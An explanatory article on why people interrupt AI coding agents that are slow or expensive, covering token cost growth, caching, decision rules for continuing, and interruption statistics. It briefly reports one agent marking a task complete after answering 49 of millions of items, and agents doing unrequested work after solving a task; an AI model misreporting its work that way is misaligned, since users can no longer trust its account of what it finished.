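# Cost, waiting time and impatience as reasons to interrupt AI agents

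## Stopping a running agent: how time and cost build up

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by using tools, for example to read files or run code. It can run for minutes or hours without human input, and whoever is watching can stop it at any moment. People often stop an agent because it has made a mistake, but they also stop agents that are slow, are expensive, are about to use up a subscription's allowance, or seem to be making little progress. Stopping an agent for one of these other reasons, without having noticed a specific error, is a cost-driven or time-driven stop.

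Stopping an agent because it is slow or expensive makes sense if most slow, expensive runs would fail anyway (a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to end). The user then saves money and loses very little. But if most of them are ordinary runs that take a while, the user throws away much of the work after paying for it. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which programmers adopted early and which keep detailed logs.

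### What happens during a turn

A turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the moment the agent finishes, asks a question or gets halted by the user. A small example comes from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model requests a test run, and the program around the model runs the tests and sends back the output: three failures. The model then reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, sees them pass and writes a closing message. That takes four rounds, a round being one call to the model plus whatever tool actions the model requests in it. (Confusingly, the guide and several papers call each round a "turn".)

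Turns vary widely in length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) logged about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their day-to-day work. The average turn took 8.8 calls to the model, 10.8 tool calls and 4.3 minutes. The median turn took only about two rounds, but one in ten took roughly twenty or more, and one in a hundred took nearly ninety or more. In the far larger sample used in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

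A person interrupts an agent by halting it while it is still working. In Claude Code, the user does this by pressing Esc, which cancels the tool call in progress and leaves the agent waiting for its next instruction, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* specifies that the work done up to that point stays. Esc also cancels a turn in xAI's coding agent, according to xAI's *Keyboard Shortcuts*. Typing a correction and pressing Enter is not an interruption, because the agent keeps working and reads the message once the current tool calls finish. Neither is pressing Ctrl+B, which sends a long-running command to the background, so the user stops waiting but the command carries on.

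### Why later rounds cost more

Providers measure a model's work in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* puts a token at roughly three quarters of an English word. Tokens the model reads are called input, and tokens it writes are called output. Output costs several times as much per token, but it doesn't dominate an agent's bill because agents read far more than they write.

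The reason is that a model remembers nothing between one call and the next. In every round the agent program has to send the whole conversation again: the instructions, the user's messages, every file the agent has opened, every test result. Suppose each round adds *t* tokens. In round *k* the model reads *kt* tokens, so over *n* rounds it reads

*t* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *t* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

The total number of tokens the model reads grows roughly with the square of the number of rounds. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) uses this result to argue for trimming the history. If 50 rounds each add 2,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the model has read 2,000 × (1 + 2 + ... + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. The first 25 rounds account for 0.65 million of these and the last 25 for 1.9 million, almost three times as much. After 100 rounds the total would be 10.1 million,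 about four times as much for twice the rounds.

Nobody has to pay full price for all that rereading. Providers keep the processed conversation in temporary storage, a cache, and charge far less when the model reads from it. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $4 per million tokens of ordinary input, $5 for new input that also goes into the cache, and 20 cents for input read back out of it. Applied to the 50 rounds, and leaving output aside, those prices give:

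| | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–25 | 0.65 million | $2.60 | $0.37 |
| Rounds 26–50 | 1.90 million | $7.60 | $0.62 |
| All 50 | 2.55 million | $10.20 | $0.99 |

Caching cuts the bill by about nine tenths. It also makes cost rise less steeply, so the second half of the run now costs 1.7 times as much as the first. This ratio depends on the discount for cached tokens. Most Claude models charge a tenth of the input price for them, which would make the second half cost about twice as much as the first. Claude Fable 5.2 charges a fortieth, which lowers the ratio to 1.4. Cost still grows faster than the number of rounds in every case because, as *TurnCost* (2026) points out, a token added early is paid for again in every later round.

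In practice, rereading is still the biggest cost. Zhu and colleagues priced their logs at list rates and found that cached input made up 59.5% of the cost, new input 29.2% and output 11.2%. They mostly studied models whose cached tokens cost about a tenth of the input price, so cached input's share should be lower on models with steeper discounts.

The 50-round example starts from an empty conversation, but most turns don't. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) studied ten weeks of one engineer's Claude Code use. The number of cached tokens per call grew 5.3-fold between the first and last tenth of a session but only 1.4-fold within a single task, so the steep growth occurs more across a session than within a turn. Most of what the model rereads in a turn is left over from earlier turns. If the example instead starts with 120,000 tokens of earlier conversation,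 close to the median that Zhu and colleagues measured, the same 50 rounds read 8.55 million tokens, and the second half reads only about a third more than the first.

As a result, even a trivial question is expensive late in a session. Vartziotis and colleagues found that requests to understand something used a median of 182,000 tokens each, although 73% of them involved no tool use. The growth is limited, because when the conversation nears the maximum length the model can take in, the agent program replaces the older part with a summary and the token count starts again from a low level. This happened at least once in 9.7% of the sessions in Zhu and colleagues' data.

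### What developers spend

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* lists the average cost of Claude Code across companies as about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 per developer per month, with 90% of users staying below $30 per active day. These figures cover enterprise use of one product, so costs could be quite different for a hobbyist or a team running dozens of agents at once.

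Most turns cost little, but a few cost much more. At list prices, Zhu and colleagues put the median turn at 33 cents and the average at $1.01. The median session cost 61 cents and the average $9.70, while the top 1% of sessions cost $178 or more. Stopping a typical turn therefore saves only cents. If cost is ever a good reason to stop an agent, it is in the unusually expensive turns and sessions.

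Many users never see a price per turn. Metered customers pay for each token or credit they use, while subscribers pay a flat fee for a usage allowance per period. When a subscriber reaches the usage limit, work halts or costs extra, and the subscriber can continue on metered billing by using credits. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a comparison of coding-agent set-ups, took 1.66 billion input tokens to produce over eight days, 97.1% of them from cache, all on a subscription. The paper gives no dollar figure because list prices "would describe a transaction that did not occur". A metered customer doing the same work would have seen a bill rise, whereas a subscriber sees a usage bar fill up.

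### Other ways a run can end early

Many runs end early without anyone interrupting them, which makes data on interruptions easy to misread. One cause is a hard cap, a limit someone sets in advance at which the system stops the work. Anthropic's developer kit offers caps on rounds and on dollars, both off by default. A cap takes effect at the set number of rounds or dollars, regardless of how the work is going. In the test-fixing example, a cap of two rounds would have ended the run just before the edit that fixed the bug.

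A run can also stop because the system fails, such as when the connection drops, the model's servers return an error or the program crashes. Anthropic's kit has separate labels for runs that succeed, reach the cap on rounds or reach the cap on dollars, but it gives server failures and cancelled requests the same label. A count of interruptions based on that label alone would include outages.

Users can also give up without stopping the agent, by turning to something else or closing the window and never looking at the result. The agent may well finish. No keypress marks when the user gave up, so this kind of exit is almost impossible to detect in logs. At least half the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected contain a single turn, and because they removed the message text before releasing the data, a session where the developer got what they wanted looks the same as one where they lost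 patience.

### Four motives

Anthropic found that 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive". This figure, the best known on the subject, combines four reasons for interrupting: money spent, an allowance running out, time elapsed and apparent dithering. They need to be considered separately because each is prompted by something different on the screen and relates differently to error.

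Spending matters mainly to people with metered billing. An agent that keeps retrying a broken approach will run up a bill, but bad luck can too, so a bill double what the user expected is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) found that the same task on the same set-up took anywhere from 7 to 18 rounds. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models from 2025 four times each on 500 real software problems, and the most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Users can't predict this variation. When Bai and colleagues had the agents forecast their own token use, the forecasts correlated with the real figures at 0.39 at best and were consistently too low.

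An allowance running out has even less to do with the run in progress, because it depends on everything else the user has done in that period, including work in other windows. The allowance can give a user reason to stop a flawless run that starts with 5% left, but no reason to stop an agent stuck in a loop on the first morning of the period. An error can be what drained the allowance, though it may have happened several runs earlier.

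Elapsed time is mostly spent on tool calls. Zhu and colleagues found that calls longer than a minute were 4% of all tool calls but took up 85% of total tool time. Some of those will be large test suites running normally and some will be commands that have hung, and the two can look identical for the first several minutes. Elapsed time can also have almost no relation to cost. A sample session in Anthropic's cost documentation lasted 6 hours 33 minutes, with 6 minutes of model time, and cost 55 cents.

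A turn can be both slow and expensive even when nothing is wrong, for example when the user has just come back from lunch. The prompt cache expires after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the settings. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the next request then has to process the entire conversation again. With 120,000 tokens of history on Opus 5.5, the input for that one round costs at least 60 cents instead of under 3, and the user waits longer.

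Of the motives for stopping an agent, apparent dithering sounds most like spotting an error. Someone who sees the agent open the same file for the third time, or edit a line it edited two minutes ago, may conclude that it is lost. Bai and colleagues did find that repeated views and edits of the same file rise sharply in the more expensive runs of a given problem. But even on the 230 problems that all their models solved, around half of all file actions by Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 were repeats, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 repeated themselves much less. Rereading can be reasonable, because the file may have changed since the agent last opened it, or a summary may have replaced the exact text in the conversation. A user who is used to one model's habits could easily mistake another's for confusion.

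## Three views on stopping an agent because it is slow or expensive

Research on agents supports three views on whether people should stop an agent that is slow or expensive but hasn't made a visible mistake. The first is that time and spending are warning signs people should act on. The second is that limits on time or money end runs that would have succeeded. The third is that the main problems are unpredictable waits and hidden prices, and that fixing these matters more than deciding when to stop.

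Most of the sources for these views are about automatic rules for stopping agents, and few discuss impatient people. Applying their arguments to someone about to press Esc therefore requires an inference, which is sometimes weak.

### Time and spending as warning signs

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that failed runs tend to last longer than successful ones, and that agents in them often loop or repeat earlier searches. The last rounds of any long run, failed or not, also cost the most. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent that has misunderstood its task or begun to loop has in effect failed long before the run ends. Whatever it spends after that point could have paid for another attempt.

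Users can't count on an agent to give up by itself. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four environments, including software repair and a box-pushing puzzle. They replayed each run and asked the same model, step by step, how much more budget it needed or whether the task had become impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated how much more they needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Lin and colleagues conclude that agents should treat a budget as a signal to act on while they work.

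A person watching might do better than an agent that recognises failure late, because the person knows what the result is worth and can see both what the agent is doing and how long it has taken. But none of these authors recommends stopping on elapsed time alone. Wang and colleagues point out that much of the money has often been spent by the time a run looks long. As a baseline, they tested a rule that stops a run after a set number of steps, regardless of its content. On their main model, this rule saved about half as many tokens as their trained monitor.

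All of them also worry about false stops, in which a rule halts a run that would have succeeded. Ruan and colleagues call this the critical error. Wang and colleagues describe early stopping as "an intervention, not merely a prediction problem", because even an accurate predictor of failure can lower the number of tasks solved. They therefore choose in advance what share of successful runs they are willing to lose, for example 5%, and set the alarm to match. A person stopping a run by hand has no such setting and gets no feedback, because no one finds out how the stopped run would have ended.

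Watching also costs something. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, give a condition for when early stopping lowers the cost per solved task:

share of spending avoided > monitoring cost as a share of spending + share of successful runs lost.

In one of the four test settings, 425 complete runs cost $28.44, or about 7 cents each. If a person's time is worth $60 an hour, 7 cents covers about four seconds of it, so someone who watches runs that cheap only to save tokens will lose money. Watching makes more sense when runs are expensive or the person has nothing else to do.

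### Limits that end successful runs

Liang and colleagues want to stop agents early, but they object to using a budget as the test. A cap on steps or spending only tests whether a run finishes within the limit, so "a run that would eventually pass can still be cut off". They train their monitor on final outcomes instead, so an expensive run that passes counts as a success. By the same reasoning, someone who stops every run at twenty minutes is enforcing a budget, even if they feel they are spotting failures.

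Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested the effect of capping the tokens an agent can use. They gave an open model 136 short Python programs, each with a bug, and ran every task four times under each condition. The model fixed the bug in 73.5% of runs without a cap and in 53.5% with a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. But the cap cut the tokens used per solved task roughly twelvefold, from 13,720 to 1,179.

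This result supports both sides. A quarter of the uncapped runs kept going until they hit a safety ceiling of 40,000 tokens, and the averages imply that those runs used around nine tenths of all the tokens. Stopping them early would have lost nothing. But the cap also prevented about 109 successes, and it saved roughly 47,000 tokens for each success lost. Even at $10 per million tokens, that is less than 50 cents. Most people with a bug to fix would happily pay that, so the twelvefold saving makes the cap look better than it was. The experiment was an extreme case, with tiny tasks, a very tight cap and a model that could only submit code and learn how many tests it passed.

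Looser limits do less damage, but how much less depends on the agent. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, raising the cap from 20 steps to 40 added only 1.8 percentage points to Claude Opus 5's pass rate and 0.5 to Claude Sonnet 5's, because neither model often reached 20. Gemini 3.5 Flash hit the 20-step cap almost nine times in ten. Doubling the cap raised its pass rate from 3% to 13%, but it still hit the new limit 44% of the time and used many of the extra steps to reread files and repeat commands. The lower cap therefore prevented most of this model's potential successes, but also much wasted work.

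*Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave agents a budget of 5 million tokens. When the experimenters stopped enforcing it, some agents improved substantially, but most had fallen short for other reasons. Agents ended 39 of the 60 original runs themselves. One quit far too soon after seeing a shortened version of its input file. It answered 49 of millions of items and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

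Anthropic argues more broadly that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly rather than jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic reasons that turn length would have jumped with each release if it depended on capability alone, so existing models could probably have worked for longer already. Within the company, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

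Anthropic also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic warns that this figure can't be compared directly with turn length, because it measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs.

This evidence doesn't show that people stop agents too soon, and Anthropic doesn't say that they do. Turn length also depends on which tasks people choose and how fast the model is, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The internal figures could simply mean that better models needed less help. People who underrate agents may plausibly also give up on slow ones too early, but that extends the argument. Anthropic also earns money when agents run for longer, as do OpenAI and Microsoft. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software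 development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues along similar lines to OpenAI.

### Unpredictable waits and hidden prices

Someone who stops a run after eight minutes usually doesn't know whether it had one minute left or forty. Pu, Cai and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users of agents for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), and one said that a task might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". The cost can be just as unclear. For *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), Latif, Raihan and colleagues studied developers in Bangladesh whose tools showed no cost when they decided whether to accept the agent's code.

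Pu and colleagues built a side panel that lets people think about their task while the agent works, and Latif and colleagues recommend displaying the token cost next to the output. Neither paper is mainly about stopping agents, but when extended to interruptions, their findings suggest that many stops are guesses made with almost no information. If so, giving people better information, or something useful to do while they wait, could prevent bad stops without changing the agent.

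The information is hard to supply, however. Pu and colleagues tried having a language model predict the length of each wait from the user's prompt and the early signs of the run. The predictions weren't accurate enough and tended to be too long, so the team instead showed more suggestions as the wait went on. The models that Lin and colleagues tested made the opposite error when they forecast their own remaining budget. A display built on forecasts like these could lead people to abandon a run that was nearly done, or to keep waiting for one that was far from finished.

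Better information wouldn't necessarily make users stop agents less often, either. One participant who tried the side panel liked that it showed where the agent departed from the original request, because this could help a user end the task early and save tokens.

### When continuing is worth the cost

A simple rule makes the disagreement clearer. Let *p* be the chance that the run succeeds, given that it is still going. Let *V* be the value of a successful result, and *C* the expected remaining cost in money and waiting. If stopping leaves the user with nothing, the user should continue when

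*p* × *V* > *C*.

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, use the same quantities to score a run: the value of solving the task, if the agent solves it, minus the cost up to the point where the run stops. They report cost and success separately instead of choosing a single value for a solved task. That makes sense, since fixing a typo and fixing an outage aren't worth the same amount.

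Suppose 100 runs start and 70 of them would succeed if nobody intervened. In the first ten minutes, 60 of the successes and 10 of the failures finish. Of the 30 runs still going, 10 will succeed and 20 will fail, so the chance of success has dropped from 70% to 33%. Suppose also that letting a run finish costs another $3 in tokens and $10 for ten more minutes of the user's time, or $13 in total.

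| Value of the result | Expected gain (*p* × *V*) | User sits and waits (*C* = $13) | User does other work (*C* = $3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | Continue | Continue |
| $30 | $10 | Stop | Continue |

When failure is twice as likely as success, a waiting user should continue only if the result is worth more than $39. The user should therefore continue for a result worth $60 but stop for one worth $30, even though nothing on the screen looks wrong. If the user can do something else in the meantime and the wait costs nothing, the break-even value falls to $9.

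The chance of success drops in this example only because most of the successes end early. If 20 successes and 20 failures had ended in the first ten minutes, 50 of the remaining 60 runs would succeed, and a long run would be a good sign. The chance depends on which runs are still going, and that can change quickly. In the experiments by Ruan and colleagues, for example, over a third of runs finished within the first two rounds, so every later check covered only the rest.

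Money already spent doesn't appear in the rule. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) proves this for an agent deciding whether to pay for another tool. The earlier cost reduces the payoffs from stopping and continuing by the same amount, so it cancels out. Two users whose runs have the same prospects should make the same choice, even if one has spent $2 and the other $40.

People can make the mistake of stopping an agent because $40 already seems too much to have spent, or of letting it continue because they don't want to waste the $40. One developer in the study by Latif and colleagues accepted code despite doubting it, because throwing it away would have wasted the tokens. The paper recommends that tools distinguish "already paid for" from "verified".

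Past spending can still be useful evidence. If expensive runs usually fail, a high bill lowers *p*. A long conversation also makes each further round cost more, which raises *C*. For subscribers close to a usage limit, *C* should include the other work they could have done with their remaining allowance.

The rule needs adjusting when stopping leaves the user with usable work. Yang and colleagues found that agents often keep working after their own tests have passed. In one set-up, the open model Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after its first passing test, and in 80–87% of those runs it then submitted the code it already had. The chance of success may be high at that point, but continuing adds little to it, so stopping can be right. *GainCtrl* (2026) describes a controller that makes this decision automatically. At set checkpoints, it predicts how much an attempt could still improve on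 a reference score and stops the attempt if the predicted gain is too small.

The user could also start again. In the example, a new run succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 33%, but the 70% is an average over easy and hard tasks, and the runs still going after ten minutes may mostly be on hard ones. When Wang and colleagues restarted stopped runs from scratch, the overall success rate on their main model rose only from 66.6% to 66.8% at the more aggressive of two alarm settings.

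Finally, the user can let the agent continue for a while and then decide again whether to stop. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), which deals with when an agent should hand a task to a stronger model, shows that looking only one step ahead undervalues continuing, because new evidence may arrive before the next decision. In the example of the user waiting for a $30 result, suppose another $2 of tokens and waiting produces a test result that exposes 15 of the 20 failures. The user then pays the other $11 only in the remaining half of cases, so the average cost is $7.50 against an expected gain of $10. Continuing is now worthwhile, as long as the user is prepared to stop if the test exposes a failure. In practice, it is often better to decide when the next test result arrives than after a round number of minutes.

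### Where the disagreement lies

The three positions mostly concern different parts of the rule. People who treat time as a warning sign expect *p* to fall as a run continues. Critics of limits reply that *p* often stays high enough to justify continuing, especially when a solved task is worth far more than the tokens. Those who want to fix waits and prices focus on *C*, which users can't estimate well and which may consist mostly of waiting. Each position could be right about some runs, so the disagreement is about how common those runs are.

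How much this matters depends on how often people stop agents for being slow or expensive, and on how many of those agents had gone wrong. It also depends on whether the length of a wait, the way a screen displays it, visible prices and usage limits affect how soon people give up. If they do, some stops reflect the design of the product more than the state of the run. The case for treating time and cost as reasons to stop requires that, among runs still in progress, those that have taken longer and cost more are more likely to fail. The stops must also save more than is lost by discarding the work.

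## How often people stop agents that are slow or expensive

The best count of people's reasons for interrupting agents comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the source of the 17% figure. The company sampled 500,000 interruptions from late 2025 and early 2026 and had Claude infer the reason for each from the surrounding session. Claude then grouped similar reasons, and staff merged some groups and tidied their names.

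| Why people interrupted Claude | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was "slow, hanging, or excessive" | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or committing the code | 7% |
| To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |
| Not published | 32% |

Slowness is the second most common reason for interrupting an agent, about half as common as corrections. In another 14% of interruptions, the person had enough help or wanted to take over, which doesn't suggest a mistake by the agent either. Some of these may also be about time, since a developer may find it quicker to do the last step themselves.

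The published categories add up to 68%. Anthropic notes that the list isn't exhaustive but doesn't describe the rest. Its matching list of reasons why Claude stops on its own adds up to 92%, so people's reasons for interrupting are either more varied or harder for Claude to infer. Claude could answer that it couldn't tell the reason, and some of the missing 32% may be such answers. The rest could include stops over money or usage limits, which would not fit well under "slow, hanging, or excessive".

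### From interruptions to turns

Anthropic also measured how often people interrupt at all. New users, with around 10 sessions behind them, interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. Multiplying by the share for slowness gives a rough rate per turn:

5% × 17% = 0.85% for new users

9% × 17% = 1.53% for experienced users

On this estimate, people stop an agent for being slow, hanging or excessive about once every 65 to 120 turns. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, reports that a typical session has about four turns. If every turn carried the same independent risk, 3% to 6% of such sessions would contain at least one of these stops.

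The calculation assumes that the 17% holds at every level of experience, but Anthropic gives only the pooled figure. If the true share were 25% for new users and 14% for experienced ones, both groups would stop about 1.25% of turns for this reason, and the apparent rise with experience would disappear. The share could plausibly be higher or lower for experienced users. Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default, and experienced users more often turn this off, which gives them longer stretches in which to get impatient, but they may also have learned how long a normal wait is.

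An average over all turns also doesn't show whether the stops are concentrated in long turns. Most turns end in under a minute, before anyone has much reason to give up. If all the stops for slowness fell within the longest tenth of turns, people would be stopping 9% to 15% of those turns for that reason. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic doesn't publish interruption rates by turn length.

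A small observational study suggests that people stop longer responses more often. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use the agent in Cursor, a code editor, on 33 real issues in early 2025. The developers stopped the agent in 11% of prompts. They stopped 39% of responses with more than three actions and 9% of shorter ones. These percentages imply that long responses were rare, so the 39% is probably based on fewer than 30 of them.

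Kumar and colleagues link these stops to a fear of losing control rather than to boredom. One developer was uncomfortable when the agent made edits that were hard to track. During a long response, users have more time to lose patience but also more actions to object to, and a count of stops can't show which of these led them to stop the agent.

### What "slow, hanging, or excessive" covers

Claude wrote the category's name after the fact, and staff may have edited it. In the general method that Anthropic describes for its Insights tool, Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, the tool groups the open-ended answers by similarity, and Claude then describes each group. If the interruption study worked the same way, nobody decided in advance what would count as slow or excessive. The three words in the name can refer to quite different situations, and they may be together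 only because the answers sounded alike.

A hanging process is a fault, so the user is right to stop it and loses nothing by doing so. The same is true of an agent stuck in a loop. *Wink* (2026), a study of how coding agents go wrong, classes repetitive loops with little or no progress as misbehaviour. Some of the stops that Anthropic's table lists separately from corrections would therefore count as responses to agent errors under *Wink*'s classification.

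People may stop a slow agent out of impatience, but slowness can also be the first sign of a fault. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes people who were running several coding agents at once and couldn't watch them all. When a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes went past ten, they opened that session to see whether they needed to step in. If they then stopped the agent, it may have been because of what they found there rather than the delay itself.

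One developer in the Cursor study knew the code well enough to tell, just from how long a test run was taking, that the tests were failing. The developer didn't stop the agent and worked by hand until the agent reached the same conclusion. If the developer had stopped it, a log would have shown a person interrupting a slow command, but not the reasoning behind the interruption.

"Excessive" is the vaguest of the three. It could mean that the agent was taking too long, spending too much or doing work nobody had asked for. *Wink* treats excessive editing and over-explanation as drifting from the user's request, so these count as errors too. But an agent can also do too much after getting everything right. *Termination Lag* (2026) finds, much as Yang and colleagues did, that coding agents often keep working after solving the problem.

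The estimate depends heavily on how the category divides. If a third of it were hung or looping agents, a third unrequested work and a third ordinary runs that took too long for the user, people would be stopping only 0.3% to 0.5% of turns out of impatience or concern about cost alone. Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown, so the real figure could be well above or below this range.

Claude may also misidentify why a user stopped an agent. Some users explain the stop, for example by pressing Esc and typing "why is this taking so long?", but when a user gives no explanation, Claude has to guess from what the agent was doing at the time. Many interruptions probably also have two causes, such as a doubtful approach that was also taking too long.

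Anthropic checked its classifications against internal data where it could, but privacy rules prevented staff from reading the underlying sessions. The study's notes describe a manual check of a different label, which recorded whether a human was involved in an agent's action. Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but sometimes found involvement where there was none. The table of interruption reasons has no comparable accuracy figure, so the 17% is best treated as Claude's rough estimate.

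### A public log of interruptions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a second large log, collected at Stanford from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their coding sessions. Version 2, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions and about 229,000 prompts from 589 users. In the Claude Code sessions, which make up 69% of the total, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. The rate stayed fairly stable from January to September and varied only between 3.5% and 5.2% depending on how much of the code the agent wrote.

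This is close to Anthropic's figure for new users, even though people who install a logging tool for their coding agents are unlikely to be beginners. Applying Anthropic's 17% would give about 0.8% of turns, just below the range estimated above. But that applies one population's share to another, because Baumann and colleagues didn't classify why people interrupted. They sorted messages in which users objected to finished work into corrections, rejections and failure reports, but left out interruptions.

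In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in the log, the agent's last action was to finish a plan and prepare to carry it out, although that action makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. Baumann and colleagues take this to mean that users often step in before the agent changes any code. Users are unlikely to be tired of waiting then, since the agent has just given them a plan to read. They also interrupted more often when they had asked the agent to write code than when they had asked it to explain or test code. Turns for writing code lasted longer, 6.3 minutes on average against 3.5, which could explain the difference, but writing code also gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted.

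*SWE-chat* offers suggestive evidence from sessions that went badly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each session's success from 0 to 100, and the researchers then read the 50 lowest-rated sessions, which scored from 2 to 15. Among the most common patterns were users interrupting and ending the session before the agent had delivered anything meaningful, and agents producing work unrelated to the request.

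The rating can't be used to establish that people interrupt failing runs, because interrupting a run lowers its rating. The instructions given to Claude list an abrupt stop, such as a user abandoning a task midway, as a negative sign and include the direction to "weigh the ending heavily". They also reserve the bottom of the scale for sessions that produced little or nothing of value.

Suppose an agent spends three minutes reading the right files and is about to make the right edit when the user gives up. The transcript ends abruptly with no edit or saved work, so the session gets a very low score. If the user had waited another minute, the run might have scored 90. The low score correctly reflects that the user got nothing, but it is weak evidence of how the run would have turned out. Choosing the 50 worst sessions makes this problem worse because it selects for sessions that scored low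 because they were interrupted.

*SWE-chat* also misses many of the people who gave up. Developers' logs become public only when they save the agent's work to their project, so the dataset excludes sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. It would miss, for example, a user who stops a slow agent before it has written anything and then does the job by hand. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if another 20% of sessions had been abandoned and deserved a score of zero, the average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

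Anthropic's later study found that novices gave up like this more often. Among sessions that hit trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. "Novice" means new to the subject rather than to Claude Code, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the interruption rates. But beginners may press Esc less often and give up more often, in which case a count of interruptions would understate their impatience. The study doesn't show whether they left because of an error, a long wait or a bill.

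### What people say, and what they do with other agents

Developers mostly cite errors when they describe why they intervene. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of how developers work with coding agents, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), had taken a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than the developer requested (51%). Neither time nor cost was among the top three.

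The survey is consistent with the logs because it counts developers who have intervened for a given reason, while Anthropic counts individual interruptions. A reason that many people have had once could still account for few stops. Developers are also probably more likely to remember an agent's errors than the times they got tired of waiting. And two of the survey's top three reasons, overcomplication and unrequested changes, could easily have been counted as "excessive" in Anthropic's table. In interviews by Pu and colleagues, 10 of the 12 daily users also said they often watch an agent to catch its mistakes.

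Other large studies start from errors, so they can't show how many stops are unrelated to errors. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), for example, examines misalignment between developers and agents in 20,574 real sessions.

There is less evidence from outside programming. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people complete 400 tasks, such as finding a flight or checking a trade-in price, with an agent that operates a web browser. Each person did ten set tasks and ten of their own choosing, and could pause the agent or take over at any point. Afterwards they explained why they had intervened.

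Guo and colleagues sorted the explanations into three groups: the agent had made an error, it had departed from the user's preferences, or the website was too difficult for it. An agent that was stuck or looping counted as an error. Slowness and cost had no groups of their own, so if someone took over because the agent was slow, their explanation would have had to go into one of these three.

The tasks also gave people little time to become impatient, since the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds on the set tasks and 72 seconds on the others. Even so, one group of users rarely intervened until late in a task and then tended to finish it themselves without handing control back. Guo and colleagues note that these users were often completing the task rather than correcting the agent. Their behavior resembles the 7% of Claude Code interruptions in which people wanted to take the next step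 themselves. Impatience is one possible explanation for both.

### Telling impatience from error

To show that some stops are independent of errors, a study would have to compare interrupted turns with similar uninterrupted ones. The tasks need to match because difficult ones take longer and go wrong more often. The elapsed time needs to match too. A turn that someone stopped after eight minutes should be compared with turns that were still running after eight minutes, rather than turns that finished at that point, because those agents had already completed their work.

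Reviewers would then judge the quality of the work up to that moment, without knowing which turns the user had stopped. If they found a mistake in 20 of 100 interrupted turns and in 20 of 100 matched ones, users weren't pressing Esc more often on bad runs. If the figures were 50 and 20, many of the stops would have been responses to errors, even if the users blamed slowness. Once the turns also match on quality, the success rate of the uninterrupted ones is an estimate of how often the interrupted ones would have succeeded.

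*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) pairs each interrupted run of a web agent with an uninterrupted run of the same task. The interruptions are changes to the user's instructions that are built into the test, so the results don't measure impatience, but a study of impatience could use the same pairing.

Matching still can't capture everything the user knew. A developer who knows that a test suite normally takes two minutes has good reason to worry after ten, but a reviewer may not know the usual time. A more direct test would be to restore the project to its state at the moment of the stop, let the agent continue and see whether it succeeds. Doing this several times for each stop would also show how much the outcome depends on luck.

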